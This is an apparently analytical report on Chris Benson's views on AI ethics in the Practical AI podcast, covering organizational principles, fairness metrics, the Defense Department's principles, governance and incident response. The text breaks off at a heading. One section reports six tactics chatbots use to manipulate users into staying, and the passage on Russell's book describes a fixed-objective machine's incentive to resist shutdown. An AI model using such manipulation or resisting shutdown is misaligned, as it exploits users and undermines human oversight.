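# Chris Benson on AI ethics and responsible deployment in the Practical AI podcast

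## Who Chris Benson is and why he treats ethics as engineering work

Chris Benson works on artificial intelligence at the defense company Lockheed Martin and co-hosts the weekly podcast *Practical AI* with Daniel Whitenack, a data scientist who now runs the company Prediction Guard. Benson argues that organizations should handle the ethics of their AI systems the way they handle other engineering requirements, with rules, checks and tools that reach the people doing the work. He made this case at greatest length in "Practical AI Ethics", a 53-minute episode that Practical AI (2020) released on July 14, 2020.

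### The podcast and the job

The show began on July 2, 2018, with an episode in which Adam Stacoviak and Jerod Santo of the software podcast The Changelog interviewed the two new hosts (Practical AI, 2018). It is still running, with episodes in its feed up to November 19, 2026. Most episodes are guest interviews, some of which Benson conducts alone. In the "Fully Connected" episodes, which include the ethics episode, he and Whitenack discuss the news or a single topic without a guest.

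The trailer for Practical AI is aimed at practitioners who want to keep up with tools and at people who are merely curious. Benson told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2019) that he and Whitenack chose the name in response to the hype around AI, and that he wanted the show to make sense to a listener's grandmother. He also said he came to the field as a software developer, not a data scientist. His arguments about ethics fit that background, since he makes them for people who build things. He makes them aloud, and they are looser than written arguments would be.

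According to *Chris Benson*, a biography on the website of Changelog, the network that produced the show in those years, he worked on Accenture's AI team and then became chief scientist for AI at Honeywell SPS, where he built Honeywell's first dedicated AI team. He then moved to Lockheed Martin. The biography ends with a statement that his opinions are his own.

His public remarks give rough dates for his ethics work at Lockheed Martin. In late 2019 he told Software Engineering Daily that he was helping to drive the effort and that it was not yet ready for public discussion. By April 2020 he was describing himself as its leader to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Changelog's *Stuart Russell* dates that interview to April 13. He still held the role in July. In September, in a Practical AI episode recorded the day after Labor Day, he said he had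 just stepped out of it, and Whitenack introduced him as a principal emerging technologies strategist. By February 2026, in Practical AI's *AI incidents, audits, and the limits of benchmarks* (2026), Whitenack was introducing him as a principal AI research engineer at the same company.

The ethics episode dates from the last weeks of his time in the role, when he had the most experience to draw on. It reveals little about Lockheed Martin. Benson warned listeners that the episode was not about his employer and that he would mention only what its communications department had cleared. He did say that the company was further along than most in putting AI ethics into practice, but he offered no evidence beyond the feedback he had received, and listeners cannot check the claim from the episode.

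### Reading the transcripts

Changelog's stored transcripts don't include speaker names, and one speaker's turn can run over several paragraphs, but context usually shows when Benson is speaking. In Practical AI's ethics episode, Benson is the one who leads AI ethics at Lockheed Martin, while Whitenack refers to SIL International as his own organization. The Russell interview is easier to follow because Whitenack was out sick and only two people spoke. Software Engineering Daily labels its speakers. Anyone quoting an unlabelled passage should check it against a labelled transcript or the audio, particularly where the hosts agree and finish each other's points.

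Some later episodes provide less evidence of Benson's views. The February 2026 conversation is available in a machine transcript that identifies speakers by letter and in places turns the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, into the "Einstein database". The Practical AI page for episode 268 lists a chapter of just over three minutes on autonomous AI in fighter planes, a topic close to his employer's work. But the transcript is marked "coming soon", and the chapter title alone doesn't show what he thinks about the topic.

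Benson told Software Engineering Daily that he was probably more of a conversationalist than a journalist. When he puts an idea to a guest, he may believe it or may just want to hear the answer. His statements in the ethics episode are therefore better evidence of his views than the premises of his interview questions.

### Why AI needs ethics at all

Whitenack opened that episode by saying he thought many developers might not see what ethics has to do with their work if they use AI to optimize infrastructure or plan a marketing campaign. Benson answered with an argument about the technology itself.

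Benson said that most people in 2020 used "AI" to mean deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. These systems are non-deterministic. The same input may produce different outputs, and developers deliberately introduce randomness during training. The systems also have no awareness of right and wrong, and no framework that connects moral considerations to their output. People therefore have to supply the values and guard against unforeseen results, and this work is called AI ethics.

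The claim about randomness supports this argument much less than Benson suggests, because it conflates training a model with using one. Training takes a dataset D and a random seed s and produces weights, θ = T(D, s). A different seed gives different weights, which is the deliberate randomness Benson mentioned. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the model is an ordinary function, y = f(x; θ). Unless its designers add a random draw at the output stage, the same x gives the same y, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. A hiring model that marks down women will mark down the same woman every time she applies, and removing the randomness would make that bias perfectly repeatable.

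Two cases from the September 2020 episode support the objection. Patrick Hall, principal scientist at the AI-focused law firm BNH.ai, brought up COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in American pre-trial and parole decisions, and the algorithm that had just adjusted the exam grades of hundreds of thousands of British students. He said the operators in both cases seemed to have tested and understood the algorithm well. He attributed the harm to institutions presenting the results as verdicts that nobody could appeal, rather than to chance.

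Randomness makes AI systems harder to test. Retraining a model produces a slightly different one, which may fail on different cases. A language model that draws each word from a probability distribution can answer a question well once and badly the next time, so passing a test once proves less than it would for conventional software. This is a good reason to test more often, but it doesn't explain why the tests should address right and wrong.

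AI's lack of values is a better basis for Benson's conclusion than non-determinism, but it isn't enough on its own, because spreadsheets lack values too. Deep learning differs in that the network derives its rules from data, so its developers cannot fully predict what it will do with a case unlike those it has seen. A system that has no values and is hard to predict needs people to decide what it should do and to watch what it does. Benson's conclusion follows from those two facts without non-determinism.

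Three months earlier, Russell had given Benson a sharper illustration on Practical AI. In supervised learning, he explained, developers are supposed to specify a loss function, which sets the penalty for each possible mistake. Almost everyone uses a uniform one: L(i, j) is 0 when the predicted label j matches the true label i, and 1 otherwise. Mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier then carries the same penalty as labelling a human being a gorilla, which Google's software had done. Russell estimated that the error cost the company billions of dollars in goodwill. He presumed that the uniform loss function was to blame, which is conjecture, but the mechanism is sound. With more than 20,000 categories of object, a full table of penalties would have over 400 million entries, and Russell argued that nobody knows what they should be. In this example, what Benson calls a lack of awareness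 of right and wrong means that nobody specified those penalties.

Benson was wise to limit his claim to AI "as it's mostly deployed" in 2020. Developers have since trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so human values now directly shape the output of many systems. People still choose those values and still have to check whether the training worked.

### Ethics as the absence of surprises

When Benson says that this work makes AI better, he means that it produces "outcomes that you expect." The show notes on the current Practical AI page describe AI ethics as making unexpected outcomes as rare as possible. This definition suits engineers because a team can write down what a system should do, compare that with what it did, and investigate the difference.

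The definition is also too narrow, because people can intend bad outcomes. One case is Benson's example of a surveillance satellite, which is meant to gather as much intelligence as it can about a foreign country. Its makers therefore do not count privacy among their aims, and when performance and privacy conflict, he said, performance "wins every time". Such a satellite could work exactly as planned and still raise the ethical question of whether anyone should be watching those people, which a definition based on surprise leaves out.

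Social media raises a similar difficulty. Russell told Benson that the algorithms that choose what people see optimize for clicks or engagement, and in doing so change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. When a company first discovers this effect, the outcome is unexpected. If the company understands the effect and continues anyway, the outcome is no longer unexpected, so by Benson's wording the system has improved.

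A partial remedy is disclosure, which Benson told Software Engineering Daily in 2019 was the deciding question for him about facial recognition in shops. Companies get into trouble when they move ahead of what their customers expect and give them no chance to opt out. This standard takes account of what the affected people expect, and it would rule out knowingly reshaping users without telling them. It doesn't help the people under the satellite, because nobody will ask them. For such cases, Benson relies on the principles an organization adopts, such as those of the US Defense Department, to determine which outcomes its developers may aim for. Whether his approach produces ethical results therefore depends largely on how well an organization chooses its principles.

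### A field that should disappear into engineering

Benson said in July 2020 that ethics would probably become part of AI development instead of remaining a separate field, just as other disciplines include ethical considerations in their core subject. He said people were discussing AI ethics separately because they were still building it from scratch.

Russell had told him much the same in April, more bluntly. When Benson asked what role AI ethics should play in society, Russell replied that he wished it had a different name. He argued that nobody calls the engineers who keep a nuclear plant from exploding ethicists, and that no second team reminds bridge designers that the bridge must not fall down. He thought it useless to have ethicists wag their fingers at developers, and that safety should simply be how one does AI. Benson did not credit Russell with the idea in July, but he had said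 at the end of their interview that it had changed how he looked at the future.

The comparison with bridges works for failures that everyone recognizes as failures, such as a collapse. But people disagree about whether a surveillance system should exist at all, and better engineering will not settle that disagreement. A profession that had fully absorbed ethics into its engineering might become very good at building such systems reliably and lose the habit of asking whether to build them.

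The merger also seems to have gone slowly. In the February 2026 episode, Benson asked Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, what safety means in AI. Benson called himself a neophyte on the question and spoke on behalf of people outside "that specific world". He may have been speaking for his listeners, as interviewers do, and safety is not quite the same subject as ethics. Still, Benson was a working AI engineer who had once led AI ethics at a large company, and he treated safety as other people's specialty.

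### The book he recommends

Benson ended the April interview by promising to recommend Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers, "pretty much everywhere I go", and he did recommend it in the ethics episode. Both episodes came up when the hosts looked back on their first hundred, in a conversation that The Changelog rebroadcast.

In the book, Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He argues that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. A machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

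Russell proposes that the machine should pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. It would treat their requests and behavior as evidence about their preferences. It would ask permission before doing anything drastic and let people switch it off, because it can learn something about what they want from being interrupted. The approach generalizes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward the person is pursuing. Russell describes the result as a mathematical problem with two decision-makers, a human and a machine. He argues that if designers formulate it correctly, a more capable machine produces better outcomes for people, whereas under the standard model it produces worse ones. He hopes AI can be "provably beneficial" in this sense.

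Benson told listeners that AI ethics has the same goal. His description of the book stays very close to the show notes for the April interview and leaves out the mathematics, so it is hard to say how much of Russell's program he meant to endorse. Both men want to prevent unintended harm, but Russell would change what the machine optimizes, while Benson leaves the machine largely as it is and builds an organizational process around it that runs from principles through policies and checks to tools.

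Benson did not address a deeper difference between his view and Russell's. He judges a system by whether its outcomes match what its makers expected, which assumes that they can say well enough what they want. Russell's central argument is that they cannot. A team can meet its specification exactly, as the gods did when they granted Midas's wish, and still produce something it would never have chosen. Benson's comparison of outcomes with intentions can therefore only be as good as the team's initial statement of its intentions.

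## Choosing principles and deciding which value comes first

An organization states what it intends its AI to do in its principles. In *Government use of facial recognition and AI at Google*, a Practical AI episode from July 2018, two years before the ethics episode, Benson went through the objectives that Google had just announced for its AI work. He said he was "happy to see" them because most companies needed to work out their approach to the technology, and he hoped other organizations would publish their own principles.

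### What became of Google's principles

In 2018, Google listed seven objectives for AI: it should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available only for uses that fit the other six. The company also named four kinds of application it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. Benson read out the objectives and mentioned only in passing that Google had also listed exclusions. The exclusions were the stronger part of the document because an outsider can find out whether a company builds weapons, whereas almost any product is "socially beneficial" to somebody.

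Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the next day. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. It replaced the seven objectives with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. In the full text, *Our AI Principles*, Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out any application by name.

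In April 2026 Google announced a contract for classified AI work with the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews with Liguori and others, the April contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google told the BBC that it follows its AI principles when it signs such contracts. Alex Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside the company, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed". The contract is compatible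 with the 2025 version of the principles but would have been much harder to reconcile with the 2018 version.

Others followed suit, as Benson had hoped, and by 2020 he could point to many press releases from major organizations adopting principles. Publication did not hold Google to its list, but it did some good even there, since nobody outside the company could have noticed the deletion if the list had been private.

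### Benson's procedure

In the 2020 ethics episode, Practical AI listeners heard how an organization might arrive at its own set. Benson presented the method as what most organizations he had seen were doing, in some version:

1. Gather people who represent every function of the organization, such as product and service teams, legal and HR.
2. Work through use cases, both internal ones (AI in an HR system, say) and those that affect customers, including uses the organization expects to have later.
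3. Name the values that describe a good outcome in those cases.
4. Narrow the values down to specific words, and define what each word means in this organization.
5. Tie each principle to what the organization already believes and, in particular, to what it has already documented.

The best feature of this method is that a committee considers cases before it words its principles. A committee that starts with the wording can quickly agree on "transparency" because nobody has yet had to give anything up for it. Benson said he chose the verb "design" deliberately because an organization doesn't just pick its principles.

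The weak point is who gets to be in the group. Benson stressed the importance of diversity, but he meant diversity of function and perspective within the organization. That leaves out rejected job applicants and people monitored by a product. He did say that the principles must feel authentic to the people an organization deals with as well as to its own teams, but he didn't explain how the group would find out whether they do.

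The fifth step also has a drawback, which Whitenack pointed out. An organization writes principles partly to become better than it is, he said, but it can't impose principles its staff would find completely unexpected. Benson recognized the tension but said the principles should align with existing policies. That makes them easier to apply, because employees know those policies and someone already maintains them. However, any lack of substance in a company's fairness policy will carry over to its AI principle on fairness.

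Benson suggested that listeners who wanted to practice put half a dozen published sets of principles on the screen at once and try to work out why each organization chose its wording. He had done this exercise himself in some detail. He advised including the Defense Department's set because the department's aims differ from those of a business. He also warned against counting words, since an organization that never uses the word "privacy" may have split the idea between two other principles.

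Whitenack brought up a paper by a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that had done something similar by machine, sorting the principles of companies, governments and academic bodies into recurring topics. He read out ten, among them fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety and accountability. Because the principles overlap so much, Benson thought it reasonable to borrow, or even steal, from others. "But at some point you do have to make them your own," he said, or they remain a set of words written down. His advice to keep the texts on the screen is sound, and might have helped him when he told listeners that Google had five principles. Its 2018 announcement had seven, though he may have been thinking of a separate Google page on responsible AI practices, which the show notes link to.

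Whitenack doubted that any of this was practical. It reminded him of writing a vision or mission statement, which he struggles with because the results seem so far from everyday work. Benson agreed that principles can feel "very wishy-washy" to engineers and data scientists. He replied that they will be satisfied only once the organization has connected its principles to policies, compliance checks and tools, and that it has to start with the principles.

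Most of the objection still holds after this reply. If principles are only a starting line, as Benson also said, a bad set and a good set may look equally vague when published. One simple way to tell them apart, which Benson did not propose, is for the group to name, for each principle, a use case that the organization would turn down because of it. Google's 2018 exclusions pass this test easily, but it is hard to think of a project that "bold innovation" would stop.

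### What "fairness" commits an organization to

Benson gave fairness as an example of a word that needs defining, calling it "deceptively simple". People think they know what it means, and then they disagree. He noted that Google and Microsoft had both chosen the word and suggested that it might mean something slightly different at each company.

In October 2018, Practical AI's *Fighting bias in AI (and in hiring)* featured Lindsey Zuloaga, director of data science at HireVue, a company whose software scored recorded job interviews. Zuloaga said that there are many notions of a fair algorithm and that with most real problems nobody can satisfy all of them at once. The transcript does not label the hosts, so little in the episode can be attributed to Benson with certainty, but he did say that hiring, in his experience of both hiring and being hired, was "way, way more art than science".

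She illustrated two of them with an online advertisement for a data science job. An advertiser could insist on showing the ad to the same percentage of men and women. She considered this strict, because more men would click on it and the advertiser would lose money. The advertiser could instead aim for equal true-positive rates, showing the ad to the same percentage of the men who would be interested as of the women who would be.

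This example uses numbers invented for this report. Two groups of 100 people apply for a job. A model selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 30 |
| Selected | 40 | 24 |
| Chance of selection if qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Selection rate for the whole group | 40% | 24% |

The model is fair by the true-positive definition, because qualified people have the same chance of being selected in both groups, but unfair by the definition that compares selection rates. It also fails the four-fifths rule, a threshold from US hiring regulation under which no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. Here the ratio is 24/40, or 60%. Zuloaga said HireVue monitored this threshold closely.

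A more accurate model would not help. If it selects a share *t* of the qualified applicants and nobody else, the groups' selection rates are 0.5*t* and 0.3*t*, and their ratio is always 0.6. A flawless model, which selects all 50 qualified applicants from group A and all 30 from group B, fails by the same margin. To pass while still taking 40 people from group A, the employer would need 32 from group B, which has only 30 qualified applicants. Or it could keep the 24 from group B and cut group A to 30, but then a qualified person would have a 60% chance of selection in group A and an 80% chance in group B. More data science would not remove the need for somebody to choose between these outcomes.

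Employers must also decide how to measure who is "qualified". HireVue trained its models on how past hires had performed, and Zuloaga preferred objective measures such as sales figures because managers' ratings can be subjective. If prejudiced managers had produced the ratings behind the table, group B might really contain 45 qualified people, and equal treatment of only those the data marks as qualified would perpetuate the prejudice. Comparing selection rates would at least signal a possible problem. The right definition of fairness for an employer therefore depends partly on how much it trusts its own records.

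Google admitted in its 2018 principles that telling fair from unfair biases "is not always simple" and differs across cultures. A principle that doesn't define fairness leaves the decision to whichever engineer picks the metric. That makes the fourth step, defining each word, the most valuable part of Benson's procedure. He didn't define fairness himself and pointed listeners to what their ethics or HR department might already have written. That is a reasonable place to look, but a policy written for human managers is unlikely to specify whether true-positive rates or selection rates should match across groups.

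### The Defense Department's five principles

The set Benson worked with most was that of the US Defense Department, which adopted it in February 2020. Its five words are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the department attached a definition to each:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
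- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and how their colleagues developed it, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

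These definitions are more useful to an engineer than Google's three tenets. All five concern how the department builds and runs a system, and none helps anyone decide whether a mission is acceptable. Privacy is not among the five. Two of the definitions depend on the word "unintended", and Benson also thinks about ethics in terms of what is unintended.

The principles were still official policy in the autumn of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the department's "Responsible AI" approach as the way it implements them. But their position has weakened since January 2026, when the department issued a new AI strategy that puts speed first. The strategy's section on responsible AI, quoted by Defense One (2026), is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and bars models with ideological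 "tuning". The strategy also requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services, and Google's contract a few months later had very similar wording. A passage quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* orders the department's chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new directives.

The office that oversees responsible AI is also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials put the number of AI use cases across the department at 378 that month. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that, according to officials, projects do not always follow the guidelines closely. The department has therefore kept its five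 principles but assigned few people to them and ranked them below speed. Leadership's priorities changed first at both Google and the Pentagon, though only Google rewrote its principles.

### Accuracy, privacy and the surveillance satellite

Whitenack told Benson that when he teaches, the question comes up of why a sensitive feature such as gender should be left out if including it makes a model more accurate on the test set. Isn't accuracy the main concern? "It might be," Benson cut in. Whitenack agreed that it might be, but argued that the data come from a world that is "broken, in many ways", and that a test set is only a sample of that world. He thought it wrong to consider only the model's performance. Benson agreed, then moved the discussion from gender to privacy.

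The problem with gender is what a model should do with data the developer may already hold, while the problem with privacy is whether to collect or use the data at all. The two can have different answers, as HireVue's practice shows. Zuloaga said the company designed its features to hide age, race and gender from the algorithm, yet it also compared how men and women scored, since speech can carry traces of gender. "Maybe" is the right answer there, because an employer can have good reason to keep a sensitive attribute out of a model and equally good reason to record it for checking the model.

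Benson also thinks that which value comes first depends on what the organization is for. He said performance beats privacy every time for the surveillance satellite, but privacy comes first at a large technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon. An employee there might be willing to give up privacy for performance, but the customers probably would not be, and going ahead could devastate the business, "particularly if you get caught". Both organizations face the same value judgments, he said, but reach different answers because they rank their values differently.

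Benson is right that no single ranking suits everyone, but it is less clear where a ranking comes from. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, a paper by a Cambridge group that Whitenack had been reading, recommends focusing on tensions between values. Whitenack cited the tension between using data to improve services and respecting people's privacy and autonomy. A list of principles can include both values without helping anyone decide how much of one to give up for the other. Benson said that this sort of conflict is "exactly why you want to have those ethical principles in place". But Google's seven objectives were not ranked, and the Pentagon's five are not either. To resolve such conflicts, principles need a ranking or some rule for weighing them, and Benson's procedure has no step that produces one. The natural place to add it would be the second step, where the group could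 record each conflict that a use case raises and how it decided.

"Every time" is also too strong, even for a satellite, because it would let a tiny gain in image quality justify any intrusion on privacy, including that of the operator's own citizens if they live under the flight path. A spy agency can put performance first and still weigh the privacy lost against the intelligence gained.

More seriously, Benson's procedure can't be used to find out whether an organization should be doing what it does, because it begins with the organization saying "This is what we do" and derives the values from that. A company that sells software for secretly reading a spouse's messages could convene product, legal and HR, work through its use cases, and settle on discretion and reliability as its principles. Privacy would not be among its goals, so by the reasoning Benson applied to the satellite, performance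 would take priority over privacy.

Benson could have argued, though he did not, that the satellite is different because an elected government has decided to spy on a foreign state, within whatever limits the law sets. That defense is respectable, but it justifies the satellite by who authorized it rather than by the operator's own values. His case for privacy at the technology company also leaves out the operator's values, because it rests on what customers will tolerate and what happens if they find out. In both examples, privacy gets as much protection as the people concerned are able to demand, and the people under the satellite can't take their business elsewhere as customers can.

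An organization can write limits on its own purposes. Google did so in 2018, when it ruled out weapons, however well they performed. These limits were real principles in a way that the stalking company's would not be. But Google was also free to delete them, and it did so less than seven years later.

### When customers are not much of a check

Benson's confidence in customers looks less well founded in light of a Harvard Gazette article he described to Practical AI listeners in October 2025. The article was about chatbots that try to keep people talking when they want to leave, and Benson went through the six tactics the researchers had identified. A chatbot may complain that the user is leaving already, mention something the user would miss by going (a selfie, in his example), claim to exist solely for the user, press for an answer, ignore the goodbye, or use coercive language to hold the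 user back.

He wondered whether developers had trained in this behavior on purpose. He said some manipulation was an unintended consequence, while some could be deliberate exploitation of users. Only the unintended kind counts as a failure under his 2020 definition of ethics.

He also said that being aware of manipulation doesn't protect people from it. The public has largely learned that social media manipulates people but hasn't become resistant to it, and he included himself, saying "this stuff still works on all of us." Whitenack read a comment from one of the researchers, who said the tactics worked on a general population after just five minutes of interaction.

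If that is so, the argument about the technology company fails for products like these. It depends on customers noticing when a firm does something they dislike, objecting and leaving. These products influence the decision to leave, and customers who know this may stay anyway. Disclosure, his 2019 test for facial recognition in shops, would also fail here, because a company could disclose all six tactics in plain language and still use them successfully.

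Benson did not connect any of this to his earlier views or suggest a principle for chatbot companies to adopt. Whitenack hoped that practitioners would build systems that engage people's emotions without manipulating them. Benson ended with a line from the television series *Hill Street Blues*, "Let's be careful out there". That leaves users responsible for being careful, although he had just described them as unable to resist.

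## Turning principles into policies, checks and tools

An organization that has finished its principles has "basically just gotten to the starting line", Benson told Practical AI listeners in 2020. If it stops there, he said, it has a set of principles that sound wonderful and no meaningful connection between them and its daily work. He described the remaining work twice, in roughly this order:

1. Map each principle to the policies that already govern the organization's operations.
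2. Look for gaps, and write new policies or change existing ones to fill them.
3. Decide how anyone will know that the work complies.
4. Decide how the organization will handle things that go wrong.
5. Fit all of this into the workflow and tools of the people doing the work, who may know little about AI ethics.

Policies come first because they usually have an owner and a procedure for exceptions, which principles lack. Suppose a company with a fairness principle has an HR policy that forbids managers from considering an applicant's gender. The mapping shows that the policy does not cover software that ranks applicants. The company then needs a rule on which groups' results to compare, how large a difference it will accept, and who may approve a model that exceeds it.

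Benson put tools last and pointed out that a company can adapt software it wrote itself, but with a vendor's product it is limited to the features the vendor offers. A company that follows his order strictly could therefore approve a policy and only later discover that its software can't produce the figures the policy requires. It would do better to involve an engineer when it drafts the policy.

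### Compliance and governance

After Whitenack discussed "governance" mostly in terms of keeping track of data and models, Benson said that much of this was really compliance. He uses "compliance" to mean knowing during the work that it agrees with the organization's values, and "governance" to mean handling unexpected outcomes by going back, finding out how the result deviated from the intention, and fixing the cause. His sense of "governance" is unusually narrow, since many organizations use the word for the whole system, including principles and policies.

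The distinction between compliance and governance is still useful because compliance checks cover only the questions somebody thought of beforehand, while governance also has to deal with the rest. A team that only checks compliance will keep passing the same incomplete test, but with governance alone it will always learn about problems after they have caused damage, even if it learns a great deal.

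### The car and the kangaroo

Whitenack teaches with the example of a company that develops a self-driving car in Sweden and exports it to Australia, where the first thing it encounters is a kangaroo. The car runs off the road and kills its passengers. Whitenack said the developers could have prevented this by thinking about biases in their data and the markets they were aiming for.

Benson said the crash violated at least two of the Defense Department's principles, "responsible" and "reliable", and that a third, "traceable", would help the team find out why the model behaved as it did. "Reliable" fits best, since it requires testing within defined uses and nobody had tested this car for Australian roads. "Responsible" applies to whoever approved the export. Traceability could help prevent later deaths, though it would not have saved these passengers.

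He didn't go into which records the team would need. Following his steps, it might keep these:

| Step | Record | What it would contain in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Map principles to policies | A list pairing "reliable" with the road-testing policy and its owner | A policy that covers Swedish roads only |
| Fill the gaps | The new rule, with the reasons for it | No sales in a country until the car has passed tests on that country's hazards |
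| Check compliance | Counts of training images by country and animal, test results, and the name of the person who approved release | Plenty of elk and no kangaroos |
| Handle failures | Sensor logs, model version, settings, and the version of the training data | What the car detected and how it responded |
| Fit checks into tools | The log of the release software | A refusal to build the Australian version without a kangaroo test |

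The failure records matter most after the crash, because several faults could have caused it and each needs a different fix. If the car never recognized the animal, the team needs to retrain the model with pictures of kangaroos. If the car recognized an obstacle and steered off the road to avoid it, the team needs to change how the car chooses between hitting an obstacle and swerving. If a manager waived a kangaroo test to meet a launch date, the company mainly needs to change who can grant exceptions.

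Whitenack's explanation, biased data, covers only the first possibility. A car that leaves the road when it encounters a kangaroo may well have detected something, so the team should check the steering before collecting more photographs. Whatever it finds, it should also extend the new test to other animals and other markets, where the car could fail in a similar way.

### The objection that governance is slow

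Whitenack admitted that the word "governance" gives him a bad feeling, because developers hear it and think "slow". Benson said many people feel that way. Whitenack acknowledged that it is quicker to train a model in a notebook, export it and copy it to wherever it will run, but said developers who keep doing this make their own work harder. If they record the data and settings used to train each model, he said, they can see what they have already tried and build on it.

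Benson answered that software can do much of the checking that people would otherwise do by hand. He mentioned Pachyderm, whose makers had appeared on the show, as one possible tool. It stores successive versions of a dataset, much as programmers store versions of their code, and tracks which version went into each processing step. After the crash, a team using it could retrieve the exact images used to train the model. But the team could not learn from Pachyderm that kangaroos were missing unless somebody had labelled the images by animal.

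In the September 2020 episode of Practical AI, Whitenack said that many teams keep their model in a single file in cloud storage and overwrite it with every update. When something goes wrong, they can't tell which version made a decision about which user.

Whitenack's argument works well for traceability, because the developers who keep the records also benefit from them, but less well for checks that mainly benefit other people. Testing whether a hiring model disadvantages women takes time, and a bad result may delay the launch. Some developers will run the test anyway, but an organization that wants it done every time has to require it. Automation doesn't solve this problem. Software can confirm that a test ran and that the result cleared a threshold, but people still have to choose the test and the threshold.

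Whitenack also recommended Deon, a Python tool from DrivenData that adds an ethics checklist to a data scientist's notebook or code repository. It comes with a default list, which an organization can replace with its own. He liked having the list beside the code. He said developers can check off even items that aren't relevant to a project, to show they have thought about them.

A ticked box doesn't prove that the person who ticked it thought hard, reached the right answer or was asked the right question. The Swedish team could honestly tick an item about bias in its training data after balancing day against night and city against country, without thinking of Australia. A company can make careless ticks easier to catch by requiring a name and a link to evidence, such as a test result, for every item, but that won't add a question missing from the list.

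### "So I've adopted a framework; what's next?"

Benson put this question to Patrick Hall and Andrew Burt, a lawyer who was managing partner of BNH.ai, in September 2020, two months after answering it himself. Burt had just described an AlgorithmWatch study of, as he recalled, 120 or more ethical AI frameworks. He said the study was titled "Paper Tigers" because the frameworks don't really have teeth. Benson agreed, calling such frameworks limited and aspirational, and said the difficulty lay in how an organization integrates them with its legal structure and operations.

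Burt advised against starting from scratch. He said engineers who are given a framework tend to say that it's great but they can't do it, whereas regulators and courts have spent about five decades working out what counts as discrimination. Unlike Benson, who starts with the organization's stated values, Burt starts with what others can already punish it for.

Hall had been collecting AI failures and was seeing one or two new ones every week. He sorted them into roughly four kinds: discrimination, violations of privacy, poor security for sensitive data, and decisions that nobody can appeal, which he also called "Computer says no". His examples of the last kind, COMPAS and the British exam grades, are a problem for Benson's sequence because both algorithms were well tested and might have passed a compliance check. An organization needs a policy that lets people contest a decision, and appeals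 would also alert it to errors that its own tests had missed.

Burt saw a similar paralysis among developers. He said that when a deployed model goes wrong, a company can take an extraordinarily long time to decide whether to withdraw it, because the company must weigh its liability against the model's value to the business.

Burt's remedy was an incident response plan. At the FBI's cyber division, he had trained in responding to computer attacks, and he and Hall compared the standard procedure with the problems their clients were having. One client was a Fortune 100 company whose board had become deeply involved. Burt said the company's responders could have completed every step of the standard procedure without learning that anything was wrong with the AI.

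He gave the example of a hypothetical credit model that has judged a million people and discriminated against 20% of them, or 200,000 people. The model could pass the usual checks for availability, tampering, data leaks and compliance with the privacy policy. The company might learn of the discrimination only when a customer complained on Twitter.

Benson's idea of governance has a gap here. It begins when an outcome surprises somebody, as a fatal crash would. But a rejected borrower sees only one rejection, and a pattern across 200,000 decisions may go unnoticed, so the organization has to monitor deployed systems for such patterns. Benson's steps imply this monitoring but do not name it.

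Burt and Hall had already published advice on this in O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020). They count as an incident any behavior by a model that could cause harm, "expected or not", so their plan also applies to harm that a company foresaw and accepted. They recommend:

- naming the people who will respond and deciding how they will inform management;
- keeping an up-to-date inventory of AI systems;
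- monitoring every system for unusual behavior;
- documenting each system's normal behavior and what shutting it down would cost the business;
- allowing users to appeal decisions.

The shutdown cost is an especially useful entry because it lets managers decide in advance how much harm would justify withdrawing a model. The O'Reilly article uses preparedness and materiality to assess how serious an incident is. Materiality is the probability of an error multiplied by its impact. A model that often misses tumors has high materiality if doctors rely on it alone, but lower materiality if a radiologist and a blood test would probably catch those tumors.

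Benson asked how a company with a limited budget could justify paying for any of this before something had gone wrong. Both guests said that preparing is cheap and responding is expensive. That is plausible, but they gave no figures, and their firm sold the preparation. Burt made a better argument when he borrowed Hall's line that "even microwaves have troubleshooting manuals".

### Do such programs change practice?

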